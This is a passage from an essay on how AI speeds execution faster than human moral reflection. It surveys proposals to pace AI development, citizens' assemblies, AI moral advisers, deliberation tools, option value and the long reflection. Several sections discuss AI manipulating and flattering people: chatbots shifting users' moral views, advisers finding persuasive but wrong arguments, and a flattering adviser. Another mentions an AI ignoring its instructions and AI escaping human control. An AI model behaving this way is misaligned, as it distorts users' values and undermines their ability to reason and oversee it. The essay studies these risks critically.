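| Sanders–Casar bill | Writing federal safety rules | Congress would ban superintelligence at the outset |
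| OpenAI's thresholds | Monitoring and safeguards | Society should decide how far AI may exceed people |

Groups outside the companies have similar aims. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on reducing existential risk, and the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement* mentions better alignment and stronger security around biology laboratories.

The engineering work of keeping AI under control is urgent, and a society that had lost control of its AI could not act on its moral conclusions. But even perfectly obedient AI would let people act faster than they can reflect morally. Slowing AI development might help indirectly, because new moral questions would arrive more slowly whatever the reason for the slowdown. It would not affect the systems people already have, and the ChatGPT of early 2025 was enough for DOGE to sort the humanities grants.

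OpenAI comes closest to addressing the moral question. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. But society cannot decide this as a single body, and OpenAI proposed no institution to decide on its behalf.

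### A global citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes such an institution. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* responds to a July statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers wrote that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now. She objects that the statement treats the public only as a beneficiary. She wants to ask people what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it.

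Her plan has three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a short statement within months. People from different countries would then discuss and revise it online. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, in person where possible, and send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The outcome would have moral force like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

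Landemore treats the available time as unknown and designs the assembly's process so that an interim result exists if time runs out. She does not ask the assembly to decide how fast AI should develop, so her plan sets a moral task without a delay in which to do it. Amodei's plan does include a delay, but for an engineering task.

The waits now proposed before each new AI model, 60 to 90 days, are too short for citizens' assemblies like those in Ireland and France. Ireland's assembly needed about five months for abortion alone. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members produced 149 proposals, took about nine months. An assembly would have to work across several waits or start well before them.

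Assemblies are also unsuited to many decisions about AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are good at working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, a task that benefits from slowness and does not ordinarily involve diagnosing an urgent technical incident. A global assembly could sensibly discuss whether anyone should build AI far more capable than people, but it could not decide within hours whether to shut down a misbehaving model.

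Governments may also ignore an assembly's recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. Patel and Wilson (2025) hope that a standing assembly would give the public more influence. Their paper, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describes one that organisers were then setting up, initially focused on climate.

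### Objections to pacing

Some academics doubt that there is anything to slow. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no sign of a dramatic change, only a helpful tool that writes more code. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called recursive self-improvement a "hype train" in comments quoted that month in the magazine's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That speedup is far from a runaway process, but it is hard to dismiss as hype.

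Competition is a more practical obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argues that a laboratory that slows down alone will fall behind, and a column in The Irish Times says that testing rules would have to apply worldwide. Neither of the two governments that matter most was receptive in September. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei made that interpretation easier by calling for both cooperation and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China.

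Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out. His first objection applies more to a power to block models than to a waiting period that starts and ends automatically, though officials would still have discretion if they could extend the wait. His second is harder to answer because the firms proposing the rules also have the most to lose from new competitors.

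Slowing AI development can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, each month of delay will leave some patients without a cure they would otherwise have had. He accepts that harm because he thinks the danger of not slowing down is greater, but nobody has good estimates of either.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar responded to the second essay by repeating his call for a ban. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Mowshowitz also thinks required tests and risk reports will achieve little unless someone can act on a bad result.

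### What companies had done by the end of November

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, except on safety work. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, though Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

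These steps count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a company that waits may fall behind.

None of the companies used its pause to consult the public about what AI is for. A law could require that, but none of the bills or outlines described here does. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass an AI law, although Trump could veto it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

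## Using AI to speed up moral reflection

Slowing AI development would give people more time for moral reflection. AI might also help them reflect faster, which would weaken premise 2, that AI speeds up reflection less than execution. How much AI can help depends on which part of reflection takes the most time.

| Part of reflection | What AI can speed up | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
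| Gathering facts | Searching and summarising documents | Finding out what nobody has recorded |
| Finding arguments | Listing considerations and objections | Judging how much each one matters |
| Checking consistency | Comparing a verdict with earlier ones | Deciding which verdict to give up |
| Hearing those affected | Translating and grouping their replies | Writing the replies |
| Reaching agreement | Drafting a statement most people can accept | Reading it, criticising it and voting |
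| Holding the conclusion as one's own | Answering questions about it | Coming to believe it |

The project imagined earlier had 90 days of execution and 10 of reflection. Suppose four of those ten days were spent on facts, two on arguments and consistency, three on hearing from those affected, and one on making up one's mind. If AI did the first six days' work 100 times faster and changed nothing else, reflection would take about four days. That is about two and a half times as fast, whereas execution in the same example became 100 times as fast.

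### Artificial moral advisers

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. Users would tell it their moral principles, and it would gather relevant facts and recommend what to do according to those principles. For example, a shopper who wants to avoid both animal suffering and child labour could ask it to check forty makers of winter coats and name the ones that meet both criteria.

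Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal stake and never contradicts himself. But the adviser takes its principles from the user, so a bigot could use it to apply his prejudices more consistently, unless its designers ruled such principles out.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an adviser leaves its users too passive, because they don't have to rethink their principles after stating them. They proposed a Socratic assistant that questions users instead of giving them verdicts. It would supply facts, ask users what they mean by words such as "fair", and point out when a conclusion doesn't follow. This would save less time, but users would be more likely to understand the conclusion they reach. Developers would probably need more than a prompt to build such an assistant, since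 the AI career guide hardly ever challenged people even though its instructions told it to.

### How well models reason about ethics

Either kind of adviser has to know which considerations matter. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. An AI judge checked which criteria a model's reasoning met. The researchers also had experts argue for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and both sets of arguments scored about the same, so the marking does not seem to favour one side. Models fell well short of full marks, and their results in mathematics and programming did not predict their scores here.

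In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think this test underestimates the models, because no single answer to a dilemma would mention every relevant point. They had models write marking schemes, as the experts had done, and measured how many of the experts' points the models' schemes included.

| Model | Experts' points in the model's marking scheme | Score of the model's answers to the dilemmas |
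|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' output also included points that the experts had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models on 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in model output and 2,542 that only an expert had raised.

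However, the two LLaMA models in the table are very small by current standards, and one of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing marking schemes. Either almost any language model can list moral considerations, or this test is so easy that it doesn't distinguish good lists from bad ones. The answers to the dilemmas, which also require a model to organise and weigh the considerations, separated large models from small ones much better. AI can probably make finding arguments much faster, but there is less evidence that it weighs them well.

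Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. In another study they cite, people rated an AI's moral expertise about as highly as that of an expert, Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. But readers may be impressed by advice that isn't right, whether it comes from an AI or from Appiah.

### The Habermas Machine

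AI can also help a group reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

1. About five people each take five minutes to write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
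2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system writes new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank those.

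In one experiment, a member of each group wrote a statement to compete with the machine's and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the groups might have preferred a skilled mediator's statements to the machine's.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged in the rounds that a human mediator won, so any good mediation may have the same effect. The researchers took their final measurement straight after the session, so it is unclear how long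 the changes lasted.

The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who mirrored the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

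The British assembly spent about 20 minutes on each of its nine questions, whereas Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion alone. The British assembly was faster mainly because its participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, not because it used AI. The machine cannot check facts either, so if participants share a false belief, it may write a statement based on that belief.

The machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. This shortens only part of a session, because people still have to write, read and rank. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the limit, but people who send a representative don't hear the arguments or revise their own views.

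Handling more people at once may save even more time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, gives the example of a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. The consultation led to a widely praised system but took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues think their method could serve hundreds of people together, though they have tested it only on small groups. Faster drafting would have shortened the kidney consultation only to the extent that drafting was causing the delay.

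According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe objects to the machine's aim of consensus, arguing that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at it and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would run, especially if they already distrusted AI. If these people stay away, the assembly no longer mirrors the population.

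### Predicting what people would conclude

The most ambitious proposals would have AI work out in advance what people would conclude if they reflected. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

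Paul Christiano described a more formal version, "indirect normativity", in 2012. It defines a goal by a procedure for finding it. The procedure places a mathematical model of a real person in an imaginary world with practically unlimited time and computing power, where the simulated person can think and consult others before writing down what is worth pursuing. No computer could run this simulation in full, but an AI could try to estimate the result and act on its estimate, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out.

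If this worked, people could get the results of a thousand years of thought almost at once. But an AI that acted on such a prediction would not be obedient in the sense used here, because it might refuse what its principal asks for today. Critics have also pointed out that the simulated person might realize they are in a simulation and start serving their own interests.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a very small experiment that compared predicted reflection with real reflection. Twenty people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. On a measure of their opinions, those who had hunted for jobs and those who had not began 2.6 points apart and ended 0.6 apart. A language model then replayed the discussion, given what each person thought just before it. In two of three versions, the gap closed only about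 a third as much as it had in the real discussion. On the reasoning task in the title, however, the simulated groups agreed too much, so no simple correction would fix both errors. Better models may be more accurate, but a single discussion should be far easier to predict than centuries of thought.

Moral reflection may also have no single result to predict. In a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a reader asks whether someone trying to solve ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest, so slightly different versions of the same person could end up disagreeing strongly.

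### Talking people into moral views

People may also need to see a conclusion as their own before they act on it. Two experiments in 2026 found that chatbots can change moral views quickly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences.

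They estimated two separate leanings from people's verdicts. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the act does more harm than good, and R₂ the share when it does more good than harm. The standard formulas are

U = R₁ − R₂ and D = R₂/(1 − U),

where U is the utilitarian leaning and D the leaning towards rules. Someone who rejects every harmful act scores 0 on U and 1 on D.

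Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for without weakening the other. Afterwards the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on rules and 1.0 on consequences, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 and 0.7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the experiment measured people's views on the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may just have remembered their answers. In a second experiment, the chatbots also affected how people judged public policies.

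In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants then discussed some acts with a persuasive chatbot and others with a neutral one. The table gives average ratings on a nine-point scale.

| Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
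|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, and the neutral condition is a poor comparison because its acts started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, but asking them directly would have been a better test.

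People became more rule-minded or more utilitarian depending on which chatbot they got, so even if these effects are real, they are not evidence of faster reflection. Someone who hears only one side of a question can think about it carefully and still reach a mistaken view. A chatbot that presented both sides might help people reflect, but neither experiment tested one.

### Would good advisers be enough?

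In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly with hard decisions, but they also expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to slow decisions down. They think some decisions will have to be made before such advisers exist, so they recommend building AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and removing the rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use them.

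Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, worries more about what well-meaning advisers would do to people's values. He argued in 2018 that human values may resemble an image classifier, which works on pictures like those it learned from and can fail absurdly on others. People formed their values in a narrow range of conditions. If AI quickly gives them great power or puts them in strange situations, judgments based on those values may be more or less random.

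An adviser could also corrupt its users' values while trying to help them. If it searches through a huge number of moral arguments for ones that convince them, it may find some that are wrong but almost irresistible. Other people will have reasons to use AI for deliberate manipulation. Wei Dai thinks they will have an advantage, because a manipulator can easily measure whether a target has changed their mind, while a defender has the harder task of telling manipulation from useful information.

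Other AI researchers have replied that people have some protection. A person's gut feeling may reject a clever argument for killing a whole class of people, and careful reasoning can correct a gut feeling. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai answers that feeling and reasoning can go wrong together, as they did in Nazism. Calling a value "corrupted" also requires some standard for telling it from an improved one, and people disagree about that standard too.

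The chatbot experiments support part of Wei Dai's worry, since brief conversations moved people in whichever direction the designers chose. They don't test whether values break down in strange conditions, because they used familiar kinds of dilemmas.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai argues that more time to think, with or without AI, would not be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, compete for status through their moral opinions, and are easy to manipulate with flattery. He hopes that humanity has somehow made moral progress over a very long time despite these flaws and could continue if nothing permanently derails it. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he largely agrees and regards fixing these flaws as part of reflection.

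Wei Dai has also suggested that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That would count against premise 2. But he points out that people can currently tell good philosophy from bad only by human judgement, and pleasing human judges may be easier for an AI than making real progress.

### Flattery and uniformity

A flattering AI adviser makes this problem worse because it finds good arguments for whatever its user already believes. Two neighbours who disagree about euthanasia could each spend an evening with the same AI and both come away more certain. They would have gone through arguments quickly without really questioning their own views, and would be further from agreement than before.

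An adviser that gives everyone the same answer can also make a group worse at catching errors, even while improving each person's judgement. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Real people's mistakes are far from independent, as the long acceptance of slavery suggests, so this example exaggerates the loss.

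*MoReBench* found that models favored certain moral theories, especially forms of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, possibly because of how developers train them. Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the Habermas Machine's statements had shifted people's views and found no statistically significant link. However, their estimate was in the direction that bias would produce, and the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

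### Checking a conclusion that nobody can follow

An AI might report after an hour that it has settled what people owe to digital minds, with an argument that would take a philosopher years to read. Another commenter on Wei Dai's essay compares moral reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone who has searched for a century without success can still check a stranger's suggested factor by dividing. If the stranger uses hypnosis instead, the searcher becomes just as confident in a wrong answer. Moral questions have no equivalent of division, so people would find it hard to tell whether an AI had informed them or manipulated them into feeling certain.

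A third commenter doubts the comparison, because a number has the same factors however people find them. But if values are whatever a person would arrive at through a process they endorse, there is no answer separate from the process to check. People would still have to check that the AI followed the process faithfully, and that they would really have endorsed that process.

People could partly check the argument by asking AI systems from rival developers to attack it, although systems trained on similar texts may share the same blind spots. Researchers could also partly test an AI adviser by training a model only on texts from before 1750 and seeing whether it came to reject slavery. But some of those texts already contained arguments against slavery, and the test relies on the assumption that present-day views are right.

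People can also test an AI's predictions directly, as in the replay of the discussion about hiring. The AI would predict what a group will conclude, and the group would then deliberate without seeing the prediction. Each test takes as long as the deliberation, but an AI that passed many of them would deserve some trust on similar questions when there is no time to deliberate. It would deserve less trust on questions unlike any people have faced, such as the rights of digital minds, even though fast moral advice would be most useful there.

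## Postponing irreversible steps

Even without moral advice they can trust, people could act quickly on most things and postpone only irreversible steps, meaning those whose effects nobody can later undo without unacceptable sacrifice. The extinction of a species is irreversible, whereas Sumner's team could go back to the old version of Bun. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct, and Anthropic asks Claude to take special care just before destructive actions. Economists have worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible step.

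### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, separately that year, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. An owner who waits can still clear a forest next year, but clearing it can't be undone. Anyone who compares only the expected benefits of clearing the forest and keeping it misses this difference. A chance to learn more should make people slower to take the irreversible step, even if they don't mind taking risks.

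Suppose an irreversible act will turn out to be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, and not acting is worth nothing.

Acting now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Waiting to learn which it is, then acting only if it is good: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Waiting is therefore worth up to 40 more than acting now. This is the option value, and a principal should be willing to wait even if the delay itself costs up to that much. (Economists use the term for several related quantities, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how two of them differ. In this example both are 40.)

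According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay has quasi-option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and people can learn something by waiting. Even then, they gain nothing from the delay if they would go ahead whatever they learned.

The same reasoning counts against permanent bans. In the example, waiting is worth 60, while a promise never to act is worth nothing. A permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, needs a further reason, such as a fear that later governments would end a temporary ban too early.

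A rival can remove the advantage of waiting. If a rival acts first with probability r and leaves the principal with −20, waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 60 − r × 20 = 60 − 80r.

This falls to 20, the value of acting now, when r is 0.5.

So far the example assumes that reflection always finds the right answer. If reflection is right with probability q, whether the act is good or bad, waiting when there is no rival is worth 60q − 40(1 − q) = 100q − 40.

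| Chance that reflection is right | Value of waiting, no rival | Advantage over acting now | Waiting pays if a rival's chance of acting first is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 43% |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 70% | 30 | 10 | 20% |
| 60% | 20 | 0 | never |

Reflection that is right only 60% of the time is useless here, because acting at once also turns out well 60% of the time. A flattering adviser that approved every good act and 80% of the bad ones would leave an advantage of only 8. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) proves more generally that option value cannot exceed the value of the information people might get.

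Sometimes people can learn only by acting. British MPs found out what embryo research could do for families with inherited diseases because Parliament had not banned it. A small trial can help. If a step has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100, a trial that risks a twentieth of the loss and reveals the answer is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58. That is nearly as much as the 60 from learning the answer without any risk. But some steps can't be tried on a small scale, such as releasing a gene that spreads through a whole wild species.

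Few researchers have measured option value, and their results vary. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the clean-up. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than basic valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to people in other countries.

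The example fits moral questions less well than it fits forests. People can't check their moral conclusions, so they don't know their own q, and they disagree about which outcomes deserve +100. The model still shows that a principal has a weak case for waiting if they expect to learn little or face an eager rival.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers think humanity as a whole should wait before taking irreversible steps. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there. People would then spend a long time working out what is worth aiming for, which Ord calls the long reflection. They would wait until after this period to take bold steps that might permanently set the course of the far future, such as redesigning human biology. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the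 book, also titled *The Precipice*, Ord describes humanity's potential as a huge cloud of possible futures, which an existential catastrophe would permanently reduce to a few bad ones. The long reflection is meant to keep the good futures available until people know which they want.

Ord suggests that the long reflection might take centuries or more. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He thought this would be a trivial delay because humanity might last for billions of years. In *What We Owe the Future*, he adds that societies should try different ways of living and let people move between them, since migration gives some evidence about which societies are better.

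Stocker doubts that anyone could enforce this. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains enough, somebody will be tempted to leave early. The more likely that seems, the less everyone else gains by waiting, and the more tempted they are to leave too. This is the same problem as with the rival in the example, but over a much longer period. A 30-year pause with a 1% risk each year that somebody breaks it has a 74% chance of lasting. For a 10,000-year pause to have even a 50% chance, that risk must stay below about one in 14,000 a year.

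Ord would rather have a few binding international rules than a world government. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that a few rules would not be enough, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Cars, for example, reshaped cities without anyone deciding that they should. Preventing all such change for centuries would take a government far more intrusive than one that only prevents nuclear war and pandemics.

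I think Hanson takes the long reflection to require more than Ord does. A ban on a short list of steps, such as settling other star systems, would leave people free to change their cities. But their values would also keep changing, and not necessarily because of good arguments.

It is also unclear who would take part. Ord asks what humanity would do if it were a single, well-coordinated agent, but in practice some people would sacrifice much more than others. Stocker says the period might be wonderful for philosophers, while about 500 generations of other people would give up gains for distant descendants. Animals could not take part, and people would have to decide whether digital minds could take part before settling what digital minds are owed.

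Reaching the long reflection might settle some of the questions it is supposed to examine. Stocker points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, and that MacAskill has suggested people might enhance their own intelligence before the reflection begins. Hanson adds that people who grew up in a static world of debate might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

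*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that stopping growth and competition would make people worse at thinking. People can get richer without taking from others when the economy grows, but without growth they have more reason to use moral arguments to win fights over resources. Misunderstanding the world also puts groups at a disadvantage in war and trade. The essay's historical example, Japan's centuries of isolation, is weak evidence. Brown's history of abolition supports the idea better, since in his account a quarrel between Britain and its colonies got people to act on what they already believed about slavery. But the long reflection might not require an end to growth, as the essay acknowledges.

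*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a reply on the same forum, argues that Hanson opposes the idea because he doesn't especially want the future to be good by present standards. That may explain his opposition, but it doesn't answer his point about a minority with a veto. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill himself now treats the long reflection as only one possible version of what he calls viatopia, a society on course for a very good future even though nobody has yet decided what that future should be.

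### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Christiano worries that competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs and tools help them win. Two rivals could agree to pause while they work out what they want, but they would have to halt any economic growth that might later give one of them an advantage, as well as any fighting. Christiano's way of separating deliberation from competition doesn't require them to stop.

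Instead, Alice and Bob could each have an aligned AI compete for them by earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping them safe. They could then deliberate at their own speed and later tell their AIs what to do with the wealth and influence the AIs had gathered. The speed of obedient AI, which causes the pace mismatch in other cases, would protect their time to think in this one.

Christiano admits several weaknesses and has no clean solution to them. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to learn, but each can use those conversations to manipulate the other. That gives both a reason to become smarter quickly instead of taking their time. They could deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other and might come back as enemies.

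They may also lose the chance to make a fair agreement early. Suppose one of them will end up with 90% of the world's resources and the other with 10%, and neither knows who will get which. If the value each person gets from resources rises with the square root of the amount, the gamble is worth 6.3 to each on average and an even split is worth 7.1, so both would agree to share. Once Alice has won, her 90% is worth 9.5 to her, and she has no selfish reason to share. If their AIs compete at full speed while they talk slowly, the result may be clear before they have agreed on anything. Christiano suggests that they quickly make a minimal agreement not to look at the result until they have negotiated a better agreement.

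Competition also provides some discipline. A community that reasons badly usually loses ground to others, but if AI protects its share of resources, the community can spend them on something absurd. On balance, Christiano would still separate deliberation from competition, but he suggests keeping some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

Another difficulty with handing the fighting to AI is that Alice can't put off deciding what her AI may do to gain power, even if she puts off deciding what to do with that power. An AI that fights a war for her has to choose targets, and the people it kills will be dead before she finishes deliberating. She would need to settle the rules of competition first, and those rules raise some of the hardest moral questions.

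### Expiry dates and delayed claims

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A sunset clause sets such a time limit by making a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In 1994, for example, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

A sunset clause can protect against haste or against excessive delay. If permission to use an AI system in police work expires after two years, the police can't keep using it merely because nobody objected. If a moratorium expires, the people who want to extend it have to make their case again. But legislators can renew a law with little thought, as Parliament did with Britain's "temporary" terrorism powers, and letting a law expire doesn't undo what people did under it.

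Treaties can postpone steps too. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force, although Norway and Japan hunt whales commercially anyway, and it shows that a temporary halt can become almost permanent. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries with territorial claims kept them without pressing them, and nobody may make new ones while the treaty lasts. A later protocol bans mining, and from 2048 any voting country can call a conference to review the protocol. Scientists can work in Antarctica freely in the meantime. The arrangement has probably lasted partly because mining there would be so expensive.

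Outer space is at a similar stage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other bodies, but it is unclear about whether a company may keep what it mines. A 2015 American law allows American companies to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims in space. A treaty could allow exploration now but postpone ownership of asteroids and other star systems for, say, 50 years, after which the delay would end by default. Countries might agree to this more easily now than later because, like Alice and Bob, they don't yet know who would win the race. The treaty would also have to forbid large permanent installations, since a company that already runs a mine would be hard to remove.

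The wait would put almost no distant galaxies out of reach. The expansion of the universe carries about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of them.

### People who die waiting

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling our region of space loses the potential for about a hundred trillion human lives, even on cautious assumptions. He still concluded that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, safety matters more than speed. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

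That calculation counts people who might never exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and reaches a very different result. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

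(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is a result about average life expectancy, not a level of risk that Bostrom calls acceptable.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. Let p₀ be the risk at the start and r the rate at which it falls (no longer the rival's chance). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after success, 1/1,400. The best delay in years is

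t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these delays.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
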